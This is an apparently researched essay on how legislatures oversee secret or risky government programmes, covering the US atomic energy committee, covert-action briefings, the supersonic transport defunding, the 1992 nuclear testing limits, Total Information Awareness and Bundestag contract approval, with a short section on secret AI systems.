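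The Joint Committee mostly used its power to expand the programme. One observer credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with nearly all the progress in civilian nuclear power. It urged a cautious agency to do more, rejected budget ceilings that ruled out projects it wanted, and from 1957 used its yearly bills to start projects that the executive opposed. Green and Rosenthal thought in 1961 that the country would almost certainly have invested substantially less in atomic energy under ordinary committees.

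The committee's defenders could also point to its control over officials. When Lewis Strauss, the agency's chairman under President Eisenhower, withheld information, Senator Clinton Anderson led the committee in a bitter fight against him, and Strauss declined another term in 1958. Senators on the committee confirmed his successor only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. Few legislative committees have done better at changing what the executive does. But people living near reactors and test sites needed somebody to ask whether the programme was moving too fast, and the committee's members were more likely to complain that it was too slow.

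The committee's members were knowledgeable, and they were also committed to nuclear power and in close contact with the people who developed it. One member, Craig Hosmer, admitted in 1960 that the line between the committee's decisions and the agency's was blurred. Stuart Symington, a senator who joined the committee in 1971, was shocked at the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

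The Joint Committee's monopoly on secrets kept other members of Congress from challenging it. Symington had sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. Members outside the Joint Committee usually received one finished proposal, which the committee and the executive had often settled in private. Sceptics on other committees might have demanded an alternative if they had been able to get the information.

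Critics of nuclear power gained ground in the early 1970s. They argued that the Atomic Energy Commission could not both promote reactors and regulate their safety, and in 1974 Congress split it in two. Some of the Joint Committee's members began to doubt its mission. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other committees took over parts of its work, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

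The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The intelligence agencies had resisted it long before. The CIA paper *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* argued that a similar committee for the agency would have too few bills to keep it busy, so its staff could justify their jobs only by continually reviewing plans and operations. Overseeing a secret programme consists mostly of such review.

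### Briefings for a few

American law still allows the president to tell only a few members of Congress about a covert action, meaning an operation in which the government hides its own role. He normally has to inform the intelligence committees of both houses, but in "extraordinary circumstances" he can limit the first notice to the "Gang of Eight": the four party leaders in Congress, and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee. He must inform them but does not need their agreement.

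A legislator briefed on a secret programme may be unable to consult anyone who understands the subject. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not endorse the programme because he could not consult staff or counsel. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope. The surveillance continued, and the public learned of his objection only after newspapers had exposed the programme in December 2005.

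Rockefeller's letter recorded his dissent but did little else. A member can also argue during the briefing or vote against the agency's budget without explaining why. Engel achieved more in 1945 because he was free to object publicly, whereas a member who accepts a full briefing usually also accepts a duty of silence. The executive may then tell critics that it consulted Congress, and members who objected cannot contradict it.

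Members also have weak incentives to oversee secret programmes well. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that overseeing intelligence takes a long time to learn and wins few votes. A member who persuades an agency to drop a dangerous operation may never be able to tell constituents about it, as they could if they had persuaded the government to build a bridge.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, an October 2026 preprint by Malik, Nayak and colleagues, relates this problem to a 1984 theory by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. They argued that legislators prefer waiting for people to bring them complaints ("fire alarms") to looking for trouble themselves ("police patrols"), because patrols take much more effort. Secrecy prevents most of these complaints. Engel and Truman heard about the Manhattan Project partly because a programme with 120,000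 workers could not hide its building sites. A secret programme that consists of software and a few hundred engineers would give constituents much less to notice.

### Six oversight bodies compared

Malik and colleagues read the laws governing six legislative bodies. They conclude that only the American committees could lawfully receive a report on a particular cyber operation that is about to start or already under way, and only for covert action.

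| Body | Right to secret material | Reports on a current operation, in the preprint's reading |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Yes | Yes, for covert action |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | No: the prime minister must agree that the operation is over |
| Australia's joint intelligence committee | Yes | No: the law excludes particular operations |
| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | No: the law excludes current operations and the government's instructions on them |
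| Germany's parliamentary control panel | The government must inform it but can refuse | In part: military cyber units fall outside its remit |
| India's standing committee on defence | No | No |

The preprint's main claim is that governments let these bodies see secrets in return for a promise not to review operations in progress. That is plausible for Britain, Australia and France. But the American committees have both access and operational reports, and the Indian committee has neither, so two of the six cases do not fit. The evidence for the bargain is also the wording of the laws, not any record of how politicians negotiated them. The table supports a more modest conclusion, that a right to see secret papers does not include a right to hear about current operations.

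Some of the scoring is too strict. Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets its committee consider an operation that the prime minister refers to it, or information that an agency volunteers. The committee could lawfully receive a report on a current operation, though it could not require one.

The American entry has a similar problem. The preprint concludes that Congress gets no notice of individual military cyber operations, contrasting the quarterly briefings on cyber operations with the 48-hour notice that the defence department must give of operations to kill or capture particular people. But section 395 of the same title of the US Code requires written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". This notice comes after the operation and goes to the defence committees, so the preprint is still right that members may learn too late to object.

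Malik and colleagues coded the laws themselves, then tested their coding by having three separate instances of a large language model code the same laws. The instances agreed with one another on 30 of 36 cells but matched the human coding exactly on only 53 per cent. Because instances of one model could all misread a law in the same way, their agreement shows consistency but not accuracy. Malik and colleagues rightly say in the preprint that the exercise does not replace a second human coder.

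The preprint also opens with the claim that no legislature has ever reviewed a decision to authorise an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon was used. Nobody can establish that from public sources, since any such review would be secret. The proposed remedy, promptly notifying a committee with security clearance, does not depend on the claim.

### Secret programmes that use AI

Even a fully briefed committee may not understand what it has approved if the programme relies on artificial intelligence. The law professor Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that national security secrecy and the opacity of AI systems make each other worse. The first black box is the security agency, whose work outsiders cannot see. The second, inside it, is the AI system, whose results even its users may be unable to explain.

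A secret AI system is harder to oversee than either a secret programme run by people or an AI system on public sale. Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to pick out suspected weapons sites from satellite pictures. If analysts did the work, a committee with full access could ask them why they had flagged a particular building. If a company sold the same system to farmers, independent researchers could test it and publish its errors. With the secret system, the analysts cannot fully explain its choice to the committee, and the researchers who might find its errors do not know that it exists.

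Human judgement can be opaque too, and a legislature can learn a good deal from a system's error rate without knowing how the system reaches each answer. But in a secret programme, the agency or its contractor will usually be the one measuring that rate on realistic cases. Members would then rely on the people who want the programme for evidence about its safety, as the leaders of Congress did in 1944.

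Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more hopeful about AI in government generally. He argues that governments need expertise to handle new technology, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for outsiders to follow. He quotes a remark by Justice John Paul Stevens during the Supreme Court's deliberations on a technical dispute: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo thinks AI could reduce the need for such deference by translating technical records and showing which assumptions a decision depends on.

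Such a tool would greatly help a legislature with few experts, including one that oversees a secret programme, but it can only work on records the legislature has. In the 1970s it would have helped the Joint Committee's staff question the Atomic Energy Commission's safety analyses, if they had wanted to. It would not have helped the British MPs who voted money for Chevaline under a heading that did not mention it.

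## Stopping a programme by refusing money

The supersonic airliner that the United States planned as a rival to Concorde had its own budget line, unlike Chevaline. Congress approved the money year after year in the 1960s, then stopped funding it in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, traced the votes one by one and wrote to nearly 400 current and former members to ask their reasons. His account shows how an annual funding vote lets a legislature withdraw its approval.

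### The yearly cycle

The request to fund the supersonic transport (SST) for the fiscal year that began in July 1970 went through almost every stage of the American budget process.

1. The executive asks for a sum. President Nixon's administration wanted nearly $290 million to get two prototypes ready to fly.
2. Committees in each chamber examine the request and may recommend less. A year earlier, the Senate's committee had taken almost $16 million off the SST because it thought the programme could not use the money in time.
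3. Each chamber votes on the bill, and members can propose to cut a single line. The House kept the SST in May 1970, but the Senate removed it on 3 December by 52 votes to 41.
4. Negotiators from both chambers agree on one text, which each chamber then accepts or rejects. They settled on $210 million for the SST.
5. The president signs the bill or vetoes it.

This bill never reached the president. Senators who had just voted to give the SST nothing thought the negotiators had betrayed them, and they began a filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending the filibuster required two thirds of those voting, and those trying to end it twice got less than half. The bill also funded the entire Department of Transportation, whose authority to spend would run out in early January, so the SST's opponents could put the whole department's budget at risk by blocking it.

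When no budget passes in time, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at an existing rate. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023), such laws funded the transportation department for the whole of that fiscal year. The one passed in January 1971 paid for the SST at the negotiators' rate until 30 March. It kept the programme going for three months after one chamber had voted to end it, but it also set a date by which both chambers had to vote on the SST again.

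The rule that applies when no budget has passed can matter as much as the vote. Delay helps a programme's supporters if funding continues by default, and its opponents if funding stops. In March 1971 Congress extended the department's stopgap funding to the end of June for everything except "Civil Supersonic Aircraft Development", and that exception ended the SST.

### How the SST lost its majority

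Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin had been trying to cut the programme for years, but the Senate's recorded votes show that he was long in the minority.

| Senate vote | What the government had asked for | For cutting | Against cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1966 | $280 million | 31 | 58 |
| October 1967 | $142 million | 19 | 54 |
| December 1969 | $96 million | 22 | 58 |
| December 1970 | $290 million | 52 | 41 |
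| March 1971 | The same $290 million | 51 | 46 |

Senate opposition was greatest when the funding request was largest. About 35 per cent of those voting wanted a cut in 1966, against 26 per cent in 1967 and 28 per cent in 1969, when the manufacturer, Boeing, was redesigning the aircraft and needed less money. The pattern suggests that senators were reacting to the cost, but five votes are too few to prove it. 1966 and 1970 were also election years, and the first Earth Day, in April 1970, had made the SST a national environmental issue.

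In the House, a change in the voting rules probably helped opponents of the aircraft. When Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois tried to remove the money in May 1970, members filed past tellers who counted them without taking names, and he lost by 102 to 86. Supporters of the aircraft then used a motion to end debate, which prevented a direct vote by name. By March 1971 the House had begun to record names in teller votes. Turnout rose from 188 members to 420, and Yates won by 217 to 203. (NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* gives 218 to 204.) Members could no longer help the programme quietly while telling voters that they opposed it. An election had also changed the membership between the two votes, so the result cannot be attributed to the new rule alone.

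Six days later the Senate refused to restore the SST's money by 51 votes to 46, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. But a legislature can reverse a refusal of money, and in May the House tried to. It voted 201 to 195 to continue the programme with $85 million that had been set aside for closing it, and the Senate stopped this by 58 to 37.

Congress cut off money for the SST without seeing the government's most damaging study of it. In 1969 a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin had advised Nixon to end public support for the aircraft. Representative Henry Reuss asked for the report under a law that entitles any seven members of his committee to information from executive agencies, but the White House refused, calling it confidential. The public saw it only in August 1971, five months after the decisive votes. When Nixon's interior secretary, Walter Hickel, sent the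 White House a letter doubting the economics of the aircraft, the White House returned it with the awkward paragraphs marked for deletion.

The secrecy did less harm than it had with the atomic bomb because the SST was a civil aircraft that outsiders could study. The economist Paul Samuelson told senators that the $800 million already spent was no reason to go on, since the same argument would be even stronger once $1,800 million had been spent. Supporters promised as many as 400,000 jobs, but another economist, Wassily Leontief, expected fewer than 3,000 in the near future and thought that even 200,000 would take 10 to 15 years.

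### What moved the votes

Bell concluded that neither cost nor environmental concerns alone could have defeated the SST. Former senator Eugene McCarthy told him that a well-supported project survives one good argument against it, has a roughly even chance against two, and is in trouble against three. The members on the losing side disagreed about why they lost. Olin Teague of Texas credited the environmental groups, while Chet Holifield of California thought most members had other reasons, including the cost, and that the groups claimed the victory to keep their donors. Members wrote these answers three years after the vote, and those who lost may have favoured explanations that suited them. The answers are still better evidence than the speeches, because few members spoke.

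The costs had grown. In 1963 President Kennedy promised that the government would pay no more than $750 million. The programme passed that limit under a later president, and by March 1971 the government had spent over $800 million. Senator Milton Young described this as two thirds of the public money the prototypes would need, which implies a total of about $1.2 billion. The Garwin panel thought that preparing for production might cost another $3 billion to $5 billion.

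The environmental argument was less direct. Critics feared that exhaust from a large fleet would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Supporters replied that two prototypes would do no harm and would help answer the question. Bell doubts that 100 hours of test flights could have shown what hundreds of aircraft would do over many years. Supporters also contradicted themselves by promising that the government would recover its money once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft, while asking members to disregard those aircraft when judging the environmental danger.

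The members of Congress who voted against funding the supersonic transport (SST) stopped it well before it could have done the harm they feared. They were free to do so partly because the United States, unlike Britain with Concorde, had no partner to compensate.

Local benefits, however, encouraged members to approve the money. Both senators from Washington state, where Boeing built its aircraft, chaired important committees and could reward or punish colleagues. Mike McCormack, a representative from another part of the state, told Bell that he had reluctantly supported the prototypes because they were a Boeing project and his constituents wanted them.

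The Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee is a better test of whether danger changes how legislators vote. Its designers intended it to produce more plutonium than it consumed, and plutonium can also be used in bombs. From 1977 President Carter tried to cancel it because he feared that other countries would follow the American example and acquire plutonium. Congress kept funding it throughout his term. Over the project's life the estimated cost rose from about $400 million to about $4 billion, and the uranium shortage that had justified it did not occur. In October 1983, with more than $1.5 billion spent, the Senate refused further money by 56 votes to 40, although President Reagan and the Senate majority leader, Howard Baker of Tennessee, supported the reactor. The proliferation argument was no stronger in 1983 than in 1977, but the reactor was far more expensive and the federal deficit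 was much larger.

The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for an 87-kilometre tunnel under Texas, shows that cost can lead Congress to stop a programme even without any comparable danger. The official estimate rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion by 1993. The House voted to end the project in 1992, but the Senate voted to keep it. In October 1993 the House voted against it again, by 282 to 143, and Congress closed it down after spending about $2 billion. Many states had competed to host the collider, and once Texas had won, members from the other states had less reason to fund it.

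### Two warheads that Congress refused

These cases give reason to suspect that legislatures stop programmes because of their cost but not because of their danger. Two American nuclear weapons programmes from the 2000s are evidence against this.

The administration of George W. Bush wanted to study the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a nuclear bomb for destroying bunkers deep underground. The study was cheap, with a final request of only a few million dollars. Although Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers, Congress refused the money for the 2005 fiscal year, and the administration gave up its next request in October 2005. The leading opponent was a Republican, David Hobson of Ohio, who chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the energy department's budget. Critics argued that a new nuclear weapon would make it harder to persuade other countries not to have such weapons,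 and that no bomb could burrow deep enough to contain its fallout.

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was meant to replace ageing warheads with a design that laboratories could maintain without explosive tests. Congress itself had started funding the work, but in December 2007 it refused to pay for the next stage, mainly because the administration had not explained what nuclear strategy the new warhead would serve. It refused again for the following year.

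Cost played some part in both decisions, since members knew that building the weapons would take far more money than studying them. But the penetrator study was clearly not straining the budget, and members stopped it mainly because of what it might lead to.

As a subcommittee chairman, Hobson could remove a programme's funding before the bill reached the floor. Unlike French deputies in 1960, he could oppose the weapon without voting to bring down the government. The programmes also had their own names and budget lines, and neither yet employed many people in any member's district. Legislators can therefore stop a dangerous programme with a small budget, but it may take a well-placed member who chooses to pursue it.

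### Money outside the yearly vote

The power to refuse money is weaker when the executive has other money to use. Congress often lets an agency keep funds until it has spent them. This is sensible for long construction projects, because contractors charge more when their work may stop every autumn, but it also lets an agency carry on for some time after the legislature loses confidence in it.

Such money can also soften a cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* notes that laws outside the yearly cycle have at times given the energy department extra funds. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress cut new money for the department's renewable energy office by $1.5 billion, almost half, for the 2026 fiscal year. It then redirected funds from a 2021 infrastructure law to the office, which ended up with only 10 per cent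 less than before. Congress chose to soften this cut, but a department with a large unspent balance might soften one itself.

A programme that is refused public money can seek private money, and no budget rule can prevent this. According to the newspaper article *Supersonic flight*, after the Senate's vote in 1971 only large promises from outside the government, perhaps from American and Japanese aviation companies, could save the SST. Nobody made such promises, and Congress's refusal was final partly because investors did not want the aircraft either. When investors do want a programme, refusing public money removes a subsidy but may not stop the programme.

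An executive may also use money for something other than its stated purpose. In July 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the leading Democrats on the subcommittees that write the energy department's budget, accused it of planning to restart and repair coal-fired power stations with $350 million that Congress had granted for capturing carbon dioxide. Their letter, published in EIN Presswire's *Murray, Kaptur Blast DOE for Illegally Funneling Carbon Capture Funds* (2026), gives only one side of the dispute, but it quotes a notice from the department saying that repairs could get federal money "without requiring immediate" installation of carbon capture. Two of the projects included carbon capture only as a study.

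Finally, the executive may refuse to spend. In October 2025 the energy department cancelled $7.6 billion in clean energy grants it had already awarded. A federal judge ruled this illegal in January, as pv magazine's *Court rules Trump Administration funding cut to clean energy projects unlawful* (2026) reports. The department had singled out states that voted against President Trump, and the judge based the decision on this unequal treatment rather than on Congress's control of money. Only the seven projects whose sponsors had sued won anything, as a congressman pointed out at a House hearing reported in The New Republic.

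The department maintains that politics played no part. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump energy chief lied to Congress about canceled clean energy funds* (2026) reports that the department's lawyers had accepted in court papers that the cancellations were "based solely" on which states the recipients were in.

### The Energy Department ruling of June 2026

A dispute over wind and solar research led to a clearer statement of how far Congress's figures bind a department. In March 2025 Congress passed a stopgap law that funded most of the energy department for the rest of the fiscal year at the previous year's levels and on the same conditions. That meant $137 million for wind and $318 million for solar. In July the department published a spending plan with $29.8 million for wind and $41.9 million for solar. Murray and Kaptur asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive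 for Congress, whether the lower amounts were legal.

GAO asked the department to provide its account of the facts and its legal views by 15 December, and later wrote to the White House budget office. Neither had replied by 4 June, when GAO published *Department of Energy—Application of the Purpose Statute and Antideficiency Act* (2026).

The main legal question was whether the figures for each technology were binding. The 2024 budget law set totals for broad accounts, and a table in an explanatory statement divided the money between wind, solar and other research. Such statements are not normally law, but the 2024 law told the department to spend its money on the programmes specified in one column of that table. GAO concluded that this reference gave the column the force of law, and that the stopgap had carried it into 2025. The department therefore had to follow the table line by line.

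GAO was more cautious about whether the department had broken the law. It applied one statute that requires agencies to use money only for the purpose Congress gave it for, and another, the Antideficiency Act, that forbids them to spend more than they have. The department's budget document listed $487.9 million as the amount enacted for geothermal energy, when Congress had granted $118 million. But a wrong figure in a planning document breaks neither statute, because a violation occurs only when an agency commits or pays out the money.

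Other data from the department suggested that it had committed more than the permitted amounts in five accounts. It might have done so lawfully, using money left from earlier years or a legal power to transfer funds, but it had not given GAO enough information to tell. GAO could say only that the department should report a violation if it had overspent.

*GAO Investigation Requested by Kaptur, Murray Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding* (2026), from Marcy Kaptur's office, claims more than GAO found, which was that the department was bound and might have broken the law. Marshall (2026), in *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress*, also noted that it was unclear whether the department had spent the money as listed in its document.

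The decision also fits the original complaint less well than the announcement suggests. It uses geothermal energy as its example and does not discuss wind or solar by name. The two statutes it applies restrict spending too much or spending on the wrong thing, so a department that simply leaves its solar money unspent breaks neither. The Impoundment Control Act governs unspent money, and GAO describes that law as letting the president withhold funds in certain circumstances.

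There was no immediate correction. The department did not respond when S&P Global asked for comment the next day. The fiscal year in question had ended eight months earlier, and GAO cannot make a department spend or return money.

Congress had already moved some way towards the executive's position. The president requested no money for wind, solar and hydrogen research in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress refused to go that far but cut solar by 31 per cent and wind by 27 per cent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*, while geothermal research gained 27 per cent. When GAO published its decision, House Republicans were advancing another large cut to clean energy. A majority that broadly shares the executive's aims has little reason to punish it for acting on them before Congress does.

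The dispute was about research that Congress wanted and the executive did not, but a legislature trying to stop a programme could face the same problem. If a department can treat a geothermal grant of $118 million as $488 million, and nobody can establish for a year whether it spent the difference, it could do the same with a programme that members had deliberately kept small. The energy department also runs the Genesis Mission, the federal effort to use AI in scientific research.

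### Why a cheap programme can escape

The SST was unusually easy to stop by refusing money. It had its own budget line, its funding ran out on a known date, no private investor would replace that funding, and the executive complied with the vote. Members could also vote against the line without bringing down a government.

It was also expensive, and expensive programmes create opponents without anyone having to persuade them. Suppose a committee has $50 billion to divide among 500 programmes. If one of them overruns by $500 million, the others must give up an average of about $1 million each, which gives their supporters a reason to object. But a programme whose failure could kill thousands of people might cost only $5 million, one ten-thousandth of the total. Cutting it would free almost nothing for the others, so the members who worry about it have to find allies by argument alone, while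 the committee has 499 other programmes to consider.

Refusing such a small sum may not stop the work either. A department that loses $500 million will usually have to stop building, but one that loses $5 million may be able to replace it from a general research account or an old balance, so the amount that members refuse is a poor measure of how much work they have stopped.

A legislature can deal with this by restricting what money may be used for as well as how much there is. Congress did both in March 1971, when it removed the SST's development funds and barred any money in the stopgap law from going towards commercial production of a supersonic airliner. The ban applied regardless of the amount, but only to money in that law, which expired at the end of June.

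## Limits written into law, and how well they hold

Congress ended American nuclear test explosions through a law of October 1992 that kept funding the weapons programme but restricted when, why and how often the government could carry them out. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since, although the law's final ban lapsed in 1998.

Restrictions like these suit legislators who want part of what a programme offers, or who lack the votes to stop it. They need more careful drafting than a refusal to fund the programme, because the executive keeps its staff and budget, and usually still has its reasons to do what they forbid.

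### The kinds of condition

Legislatures mainly use five kinds of condition, and section 507 of the US *Public Law 102-377* (1992) contains all of them. The section is usually called the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment, after its three Senate sponsors.

| Condition | What it does | In the 1992 law |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited activity | Rules out an act or a purpose | With narrow exceptions, the government could test only weapons fitted with modern safety features |
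| Numerical cap | Limits the amount | Five tests in each reporting period and 15 over four fiscal years |
| Expiry date | Ends permission on a fixed day | No tests after 30 September 1996 |
| Required report | Makes the executive explain its plans | The president had to send Congress a yearly report on planned tests, then wait 90 days |
| Further vote | Gives members another decision before the next step | Congress could pass a resolution against the plan within the 90 days |

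The law imposed a nine-month halt, until July 1993, before any of these tests could begin. It covered money provided by any law in any year, unlike the 1971 ban on producing a supersonic airliner.

The further vote was a weaker check than it looks, because tests could go ahead unless Congress passed a joint resolution against them, which the president could veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* gives a Senate vote of 55 to 40 for the 1992 limits. If the same senators had later split the same way over a testing plan, the 55 opponents would have been nine votes short of overriding a veto. If the law had instead required Congress to approve each plan, those 55 votes would have been more than enough to block it.

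### How the testing law came about

In October 1991 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted his country's nuclear tests for a year. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, by the physicist von Hippel (2019), recounts how members of both American parties responded with bills to do the same. In June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt that would end if any former Soviet republic tested, according to LCV, an environmental group that tracks members' votes.

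The Senate's appropriations committee wanted to ban all tests except those for safety. Senator Johnston of Louisiana defended this version, saying he understood that the government planned four or five tests that year, all but one for safety (Congressional Record, August 1992). The ban would therefore have stopped about one test. Hatfield and his colleagues replaced it with the system of caps, reports and deadlines.

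Their text had no exception for foreign tests, but the final law lifts the ban after September 1996 if a foreign state tests. Graham (2021), who was general counsel of the government's arms control agency, recalls in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* that drafts first mentioned only Russia, and that the sponsors widened the exception to any nation as a concession to the White House. He says the White House hoped China would test after the United States had used up its 15 tests.

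President George H. W. Bush opposed section 507 but signed the law a month before the 1992 election. An American president has to accept or veto a bill as a whole, and Graham says Bush signed this one because it also funded the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. Consistent with that account, Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, praised the collider and its 7,000 jobs before calling the testing limits "highly objectionable" and promising to seek new legislation. The testing limits stayed in place after Congress cancelled the collider a year later.

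### Whether a pause was coming anyway

Testing was already declining when Congress acted. Russia and France had stopped, and in July 1992 Bush had set his own limits on the purpose, number and size of American tests. Bill Clinton, who defeated him that November, had promised to negotiate a worldwide ban.

But neither president planned to stop testing at once. Bush wrote in his signing statement that the country had to keep testing regardless of what others did. At the Nevada test site, workers had drilled a hole 1,600 feet deep for a British warhead test in the spring of 1993. Clinton favoured a phased approach, and officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton May OK Resuming Underground Nuclear Tests* expected him to let testing resume and reaffirm a ban from 1996. In the summer of 1993, his options still included nine more explosions, according to The Independent's *Clinton to extend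 ban on nuclear testing*. Without the law, the government would very probably have tested again that year.

The law also forced Clinton to decide within months of taking office. Graham remembers that at first all the national security agencies wanted to carry out the permitted tests. The secretaries of state and defence argued that the government should do 15 tests because that was the political deal of 1992, although Congress had set 15 as a maximum.

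The restriction on the tests' purpose did more than the cap to prevent them. The law reserved most of the tests for new safety features, but the military did not want to buy those features, which Graham says would have cost about $6 billion. The navy had rejected the only feature the weapons laboratories proposed for its missiles, an explosive that is hard to set off by accident. For a reliability test, the president had to certify to Congress that it was vital to national security, and von Hippel saw no sign that the laboratories had specific doubts about any weapon.

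Officials asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests. She asked for time, heard from outside critics as well as the laboratories, and decided that none was necessary. Clinton agreed and extended the halt on 3 July.

Von Hippel and Graham argued against the tests at the time, so they may overstate how weak the case for them was. Graham also gives weight to diplomacy, because the United States was about to ask other countries to make the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons permanent. The laboratories were also well paid for their cooperation. Von Hippel recalls one director offering, in effect, to accept the halt if the laboratories got as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The White House later protected a minimum budget of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme.

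China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1993. Clinton then issued a directive telling the energy department to prepare for possible tests in 1994, provided the law's notification and review conditions were met (White House, 1993). The United States did not test, but the directive is good evidence that officials took those conditions seriously.

### American testing policy after the ban lapsed

The ban that began on 30 September 1996 lasted about twenty months. Under the law's own terms, it ended when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In 1999 the Senate rejected the worldwide test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes the American halt in testing as voluntary.

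The law may have continued to affect policy after the ban lapsed. The laboratories had used the years without tests to build a costly alternative based on computer simulation and non-explosive experiments, and the government now expects to need 24 to 36 months to prepare a test. But later presidents may simply have had no reason to test, and we cannot tell from the long halt which explanation is right.

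In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was hard to interpret because the energy department does the testing, as *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out. A State Department official told senators in March that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out underground explosions (Newsmax, *State Dept*, 2026).

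Two months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, saw no technical need for an explosive test but thought the president might have other reasons to order one. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, said the decision was the president's (TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*). On 30 September 2026 the agency set off an underground explosion in Nevada, which NNSA (2026) describes as chemical and meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

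Section 507 no longer gives members of Congress a way to object to a nuclear test. To stop one, they would have to pass a new limit or refuse the funding, which is hard to identify in the budget. The NNSA has not funded test readiness as a separate programme since 2010. It pays for the work from larger accounts, including one for which it requested $4.2 billion for the 2026 fiscal year.

### Total Information Awareness

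In 2003 Congress cut off money for a surveillance research programme but exempted part of the work in the same sentence of the law. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran Total Information Awareness (TIA), later renamed Terrorism Information Awareness, to develop tools for searching public and private records for signs of terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* reports that DARPA was spending $10 million that year on a prototype and $137.5 million on research that might feed into it.

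Congress first required a report. An amendment by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon gave the defence secretary, the director of central intelligence and the attorney general until 20 May 2003 to explain the programme in detail or face a loss of funds. Such a deadline gives officials a financial reason to answer. The energy department faced no such penalty when it ignored the audit office's questions about its spending in 2025.

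That September, Congress went further and banned spending money from any law on TIA, as set out in Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Anticipating a change of name or department, Congress defined the programme to include "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government, as well as the individual components that DARPA had developed. It also ordered the office running TIA to close immediately.

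The exemption covered "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, as described in a classified annex. Agencies were free to develop these tools but could deploy them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

In Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), Senator Ron Wyden declared the Terrorism Information Awareness programme over. The Associated Press later learned from congressional, federal and research officials that some of its projects had moved to intelligence offices. The AP report, published by CBS News as *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*, adds that Congress had not touched a separate $64 million programme of similar research at another agency.

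The transfers were not necessarily a breach, since Congress had authorised and funded the exempted work. But outsiders could not tell whether a given project fell within the exemption, because both the budget for the work and its full definition were secret, according to IEEE Spectrum. Officials and members of Congress with access to the annex knew that some of the programme's tools could survive, although voters had heard that it had ended.

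The similar programme at the other agency shows a different weakness. The definition covered only TIA's successors and components, so it missed this research, which had developed separately. A ban on any agency searching Americans' private records without a court order would have covered both programmes, but it would have been much harder to pass. Police and intelligence agencies already search records for many accepted purposes and would have asked for exceptions.

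The 2003 law still had some effect. It closed an office and, at least on paper, kept the exempted tools from being used on Americans at home. But according to the privacy group EPIC, new guidelines in 2012 let the National Counterterrorism Center track citizens suspected of no crime for up to five years. EPIC compared this with the programme Congress had stopped.

### Germany's approval of each large contract

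The budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, must approve every defence contract worth more than €25 million. The finance ministry submits each contract, and a member from each party group, including opposition groups, reports on it. The threshold depends only on price, so the committee sees ordinary equipment as well as new weapons. For example, the Bundestag committee agenda *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung* includes an order for 115 mobile field kitchens.

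This rule let the Bundestag decide separately whether to acquire a drone and whether to arm it. The defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, had pushed since early 2016 to lease the Heron TP, an Israeli aircraft that can carry missiles. The committee approved the lease in June 2018 (DW's *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones*, 2018), but the lease allowed only unarmed reconnaissance (Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*). The Social Democrats, the junior partner in Angela Merkel's coalition, then blocked a plan to add weapons.

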